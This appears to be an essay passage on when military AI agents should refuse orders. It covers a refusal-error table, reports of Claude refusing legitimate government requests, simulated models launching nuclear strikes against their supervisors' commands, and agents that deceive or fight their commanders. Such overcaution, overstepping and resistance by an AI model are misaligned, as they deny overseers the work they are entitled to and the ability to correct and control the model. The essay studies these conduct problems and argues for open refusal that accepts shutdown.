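Military law suggests a compromise. An agent could presume that an order is lawful, refuse it if it is manifestly unlawful, and change its conduct as soon as a court or legislature rules. Such an agent would refuse to assassinate a president's rival, but it would probably have taken part in the 2025 deployment to Los Angeles until a judge ruled against the government, as the troops did.

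South Korea's martial law in 2024 is a harder test of the rule that AI agents should presume orders are lawful unless they are manifestly unlawful. Soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, which helped the National Assembly vote against martial law in time. An AI agent that presumed its orders were lawful would have had no reason to be slow. It might have cleared the chamber before the vote unless it recognised that order as manifestly unlawful.

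A specific rule would be safer than hoping for that. Forethought recommends that developers explicitly forbid their models to help with coups. Such a rule could forbid agents to stop a legislature from meeting, a court from sitting or officials from counting votes, whatever emergency the president has declared. An agent can recognise these acts far more easily than it can judge whether an emergency is real. The rule would not cover a ruler who took power by small, arguably legal steps.

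### How often a refusal would be wrong

Unlawful orders are probably rare, which makes mistaken refusals a bigger problem than they seem. Suppose, for illustration, that an army gives its agents a million orders, 100 of them unlawful. A cautious agent refuses 99 per cent of the unlawful orders and one in 1,000 of the lawful ones. A more deferential agent refuses 80 per cent of the unlawful orders and only one in 100,000 of the lawful ones.

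| Agent | Unlawful orders it refuses | Lawful orders it refuses | Share of its refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| Deferential | 80 | About 10 | 89% |

If commanders found that ten out of eleven refusals were mistakes, they would soon look for a way to override all refusals. The deferential agent misses more unlawful orders, but people would have reason to take its refusals seriously. It is probably the better choice if the 20 unlawful orders it misses are mostly borderline cases.

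There is some evidence of mistaken refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin interpreted the health agency's problem differently because the agency had not been using the version made for government. She found that the two disputed limits on the Pentagon's version existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

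Models can also disobey by going further than ordered. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands. The models are old now, but the result shows that an agent willing to disobey isn't necessarily more restrained.

A commander can arrest the first soldier who refuses an order before others follow, but copies of one AI model that receive the same order will tend to refuse together. A mistaken refusal could therefore disable a whole force. The commander can also respond to a refusal by installing a different model. In 1989 China's leaders had to find other officers to carry out the order Xu Qinxian had refused, and replacing software could be much quicker. So a legal duty to refuse achieves little unless the law also controls who may retrain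 or replace the agent.

### Whether refusing differs from resisting

At My Lai in 1968, an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed several times to help the villagers. He told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on the villagers or on him. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, ask whether a drone could do what he did. A drone that only warned soldiers that they were shooting civilians would be a coach, in their terms, because the soldiers could ignore it. If it also reported them to headquarters, they could still ignore it but might face consequences. If it threatened to fire on them, it would be an enforcer. Probasco and Jang don't recommend any of these designs, but want commanders to understand what they would be choosing.

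An agent that declines to act leaves the decision with people, who can argue with it, overrule it or do the job themselves. An agent that deceives its commander, disables other weapons or fights back takes that decision from them. If the agent has misjudged the order, resisting may get people killed, while refusing only causes delay. Mythos 5's invalid arguments all supported what it was already doing, which is a good reason not to let a model act on its own conclusion that force is justified.

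The judges in the Anthropic case disagreed about a similar question, whether a company that openly limits the use of its system can be a supply-chain risk. The law defines that risk partly as the danger that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority looked at what the company did and not why. The majority read "manipulate" as covering skilful control of any kind, so openly declared limits could count. Henderson thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", which would exclude open refusal.

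The majority is still right that timing matters. A supplier that refuses before signing lets the government go elsewhere, and an agent that refuses a task at the start lets a commander send someone else. A missile-defence system that stops halfway through an attack leaves no time for either. The government should therefore know about and test the limits on such a system beforehand.

Soldiers are supposed to refuse unlawful orders openly and then submit to a court. An AI agent could follow a similar rule by stating its refusal, recording the order and accepting shutdown, as Microsoft's draft code already requires of its models. A determined ruler could replace the agent, so its refusal would delay him and leave evidence but not stop him. Reporting to headquarters would be useless if headquarters had given the order, so the record would have to go automatically to a court or legislature that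 could act before the replacement was running.
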